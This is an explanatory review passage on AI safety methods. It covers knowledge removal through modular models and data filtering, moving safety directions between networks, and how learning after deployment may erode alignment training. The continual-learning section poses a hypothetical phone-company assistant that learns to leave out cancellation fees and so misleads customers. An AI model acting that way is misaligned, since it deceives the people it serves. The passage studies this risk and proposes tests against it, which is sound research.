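If developers delete the only part of a model that contains knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous, the model cannot use that knowledge to answer any request, whether or not it recognizes the request as harmful. In the earlier example with 20 languages and 10 formats, the deletion would cover all 200 ways of asking. Refusal training would have to transfer to each of them, and the model would still have to answer harmless questions that look similar.

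Removal requires the earlier separation to be thorough. If Swahili virology texts lacked a label, their content could end up in the main model. Roland and colleagues tested this by removing half the labels and leaving all the modules on for unlabelled text. The relevant module still learned much more from that text than the other modules did. GRAM then removed knowledge better than filtering, which had let the unlabelled text into its general data.

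Filtering can also leave much of the knowledge in the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about weapons from pretraining data, which reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing.

Removing knowledge from a model cannot achieve many of the aims of alignment training. A model without virology knowledge may still try to help with an attack, but do it badly. Deleting a subject also doesn't make a model honest, because the model can lie about any subject it still knows. Honesty requires the model to use its knowledge in each new situation and to resist any reason it has to say something false.

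### Moving a safety direction between models

All the designs so far train a safety part for one model. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested whether a direction found in one network also works in another. They took directions from language models and used them in image generators, which process the prompt with separate text encoders.

First they ran 1,000 pairs of prompts through a language model. The prompts in each pair described nearly the same scene, but one was unsafe. For example, it might mention a bloodied corpse instead of a man lying still. They then averaged the differences between the model's representations of the two prompts to get a direction from unsafe to safe.

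That vector has no meaning in another model, where the same position in the list of numbers may encode something unrelated. To translate it, the researchers ran 27,000 harmless texts through both models and fitted a mapping from the first model's representation of each text to the second's. They applied the mapping to the safety vector, set its length separately, and added the result to the representation of every prompt in the image generator.

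The table gives the share of prompts that led to unsafe images. The transferred direction comes from Llama-3.1-8B through a linear mapping.

| Image generator | Unchanged | Random direction | Generator's own safety direction | Transferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 28.1% | 8.5% | 11.0% |
| Flux1-Dev | 28.6% | 29.9% | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 17.1% |
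| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 10.5% |

The transferred direction worked almost as well as one found in the generator itself. In the two Flux models, a random direction did little or nothing, so the transferred one must have carried useful information. In the other two models, a random direction accounted for a large part of the reduction, perhaps because it simply damaged the images. A stricter mapping, which only rotates the vectors, reduced Z-Image-Turbo's rate to 0.2%, but image quality fell sharply.

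The two networks share no parameters, but the transfer still needed a trained mapping that matches combinations of numbers in one network to combinations in the other. A linear mapping between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions has about 16.8 million entries. The mapping is trained without unsafe texts, so it can translate the safety direction only if the features that make up that direction, such as blood or nudity, also vary in a similar way among harmless texts.

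The study shows that separate networks represent harmful content in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about alignment training, because the direction comes from differences in content and not from anything a model learned about how to behave. The same push also applies to all prompts, so the generators do not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Learning after deployment

Alignment training is usually among the last changes to a model before release. If a model keeps learning afterwards, its later updates may go into a private memory or a new module that alignment training did not modify.

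The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that learning on the job could undermine a model's safety training. A developer can choose the training data before release, but on the job a model learns from whatever helps with its work. Suppose an assistant at a phone company stores the lesson that more customers sign up when it leaves out the cancellation fee. It would retrieve that lesson when customers later asked about prices, and it might mislead them even though the parameters shaped by its honesty training had not changed.

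Testing before release would also become less informative, because it is hard to simulate months of accumulated memories. If many copies of a model share one memory, a bad lesson learned by one copy could reach all of them.

The same separation could protect alignment training. If a question doesn't retrieve the lesson about fees, the model answers it as before. Lin and colleagues found that updating a few memory slots caused little forgetting, although they measured factual knowledge, not safety. By contrast, updates to shared parameters can quickly damage safety training. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) note that with existing methods, it has been difficult to make models withstand more than a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

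The safety of the later learning therefore depends partly on how easily developers can inspect and limit it. They can read, filter or delete memories stored as text, and they can restrict how far weight updates move a model from the version they tested. The essay also suggests giving a model a little more character training each day, and retraining it quickly when it misbehaves in a new situation. But text memories are easier to copy, so a bad lesson might spread more easily between systems.

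The essay supports its claim with argument and analogy, such as salespeople who become more manipulative on the job. Researchers could test the claim by giving an aligned model private memories from tasks that reward misleading people, then comparing its honesty on questions that retrieve those memories with its honesty on questions that don't.

A model can lose old behaviour even if its old parameters stay unchanged. A new memory changes the representations that later layers receive, so an input might no longer trigger a refusal, even though those layers could still produce one. *SEUF* describes a similar side effect, in which unlearning changes routing.

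### A test with some modules inactive

No published study appears to have trained a model to be safe while some of its modules were off and then tested it with those modules on. Such an experiment could measure how much alignment training depends on shared parameters:

1. **Build two models.** Pretrain a model with removable modules and a dense model on the same data. One module might hold most of the medical knowledge. With that module on, the two models should do equally well on medical exams, so that poor ability does not pass for safety.
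2. **Train safety without the module.** Switch the medical module off and train the modular model on refusals and honest answers about other subjects. Give the dense model the same examples.
3. **Test with the module on.** Ask both models harmful medical questions and harmless ones with nearly the same wording, to measure harmful responses and over-refusal. For honesty, use medical questions that both models answer correctly under normal conditions, then give them a reason to lie.
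4. **Record the overlap.** For each test question, measure how much of the computation runs through parameters that safety training changed.

Medical questions are new to the safety training of both models. The dense model therefore shows how much transfer suffers from the new subject alone, and any further loss in the modular model would point to its design. Transfer could be measured as

(fall in harmful responses on medical questions) ÷ (fall in harmful responses on trained subjects)

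Suppose both models start at 60% on all subjects and fall to 6% on the trained ones. If the dense model falls to 12% on medical questions, its transfer is 48/54, or 0.89. If the modular model falls only to 30%, its transfer is 30/54, or 0.56.

A gap like this could also appear because the rest of the model adapted to the medical module's absence during safety training, so switching the module back on disrupted refusals. Researchers could check this by training another copy with the module on but frozen. If the gap disappeared, this disruption would be a better explanation than the module's lack of safety training.

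Other copies could vary the overlap directly. In one, safety training would change only the parts that all inputs use. In another, it would change only a different removable module, which the researchers would switch off before the medical test. The medical answers should then be identical to those from before safety training, and any difference would mean there was a mistake in the set-up.

Each version would need several training runs, since Feng and colleagues found that honesty can vary widely between runs of the same procedure. If a gap remained, the researchers could add safety examples a few at a time, with the medical module on, to see how many are needed to close the gap.
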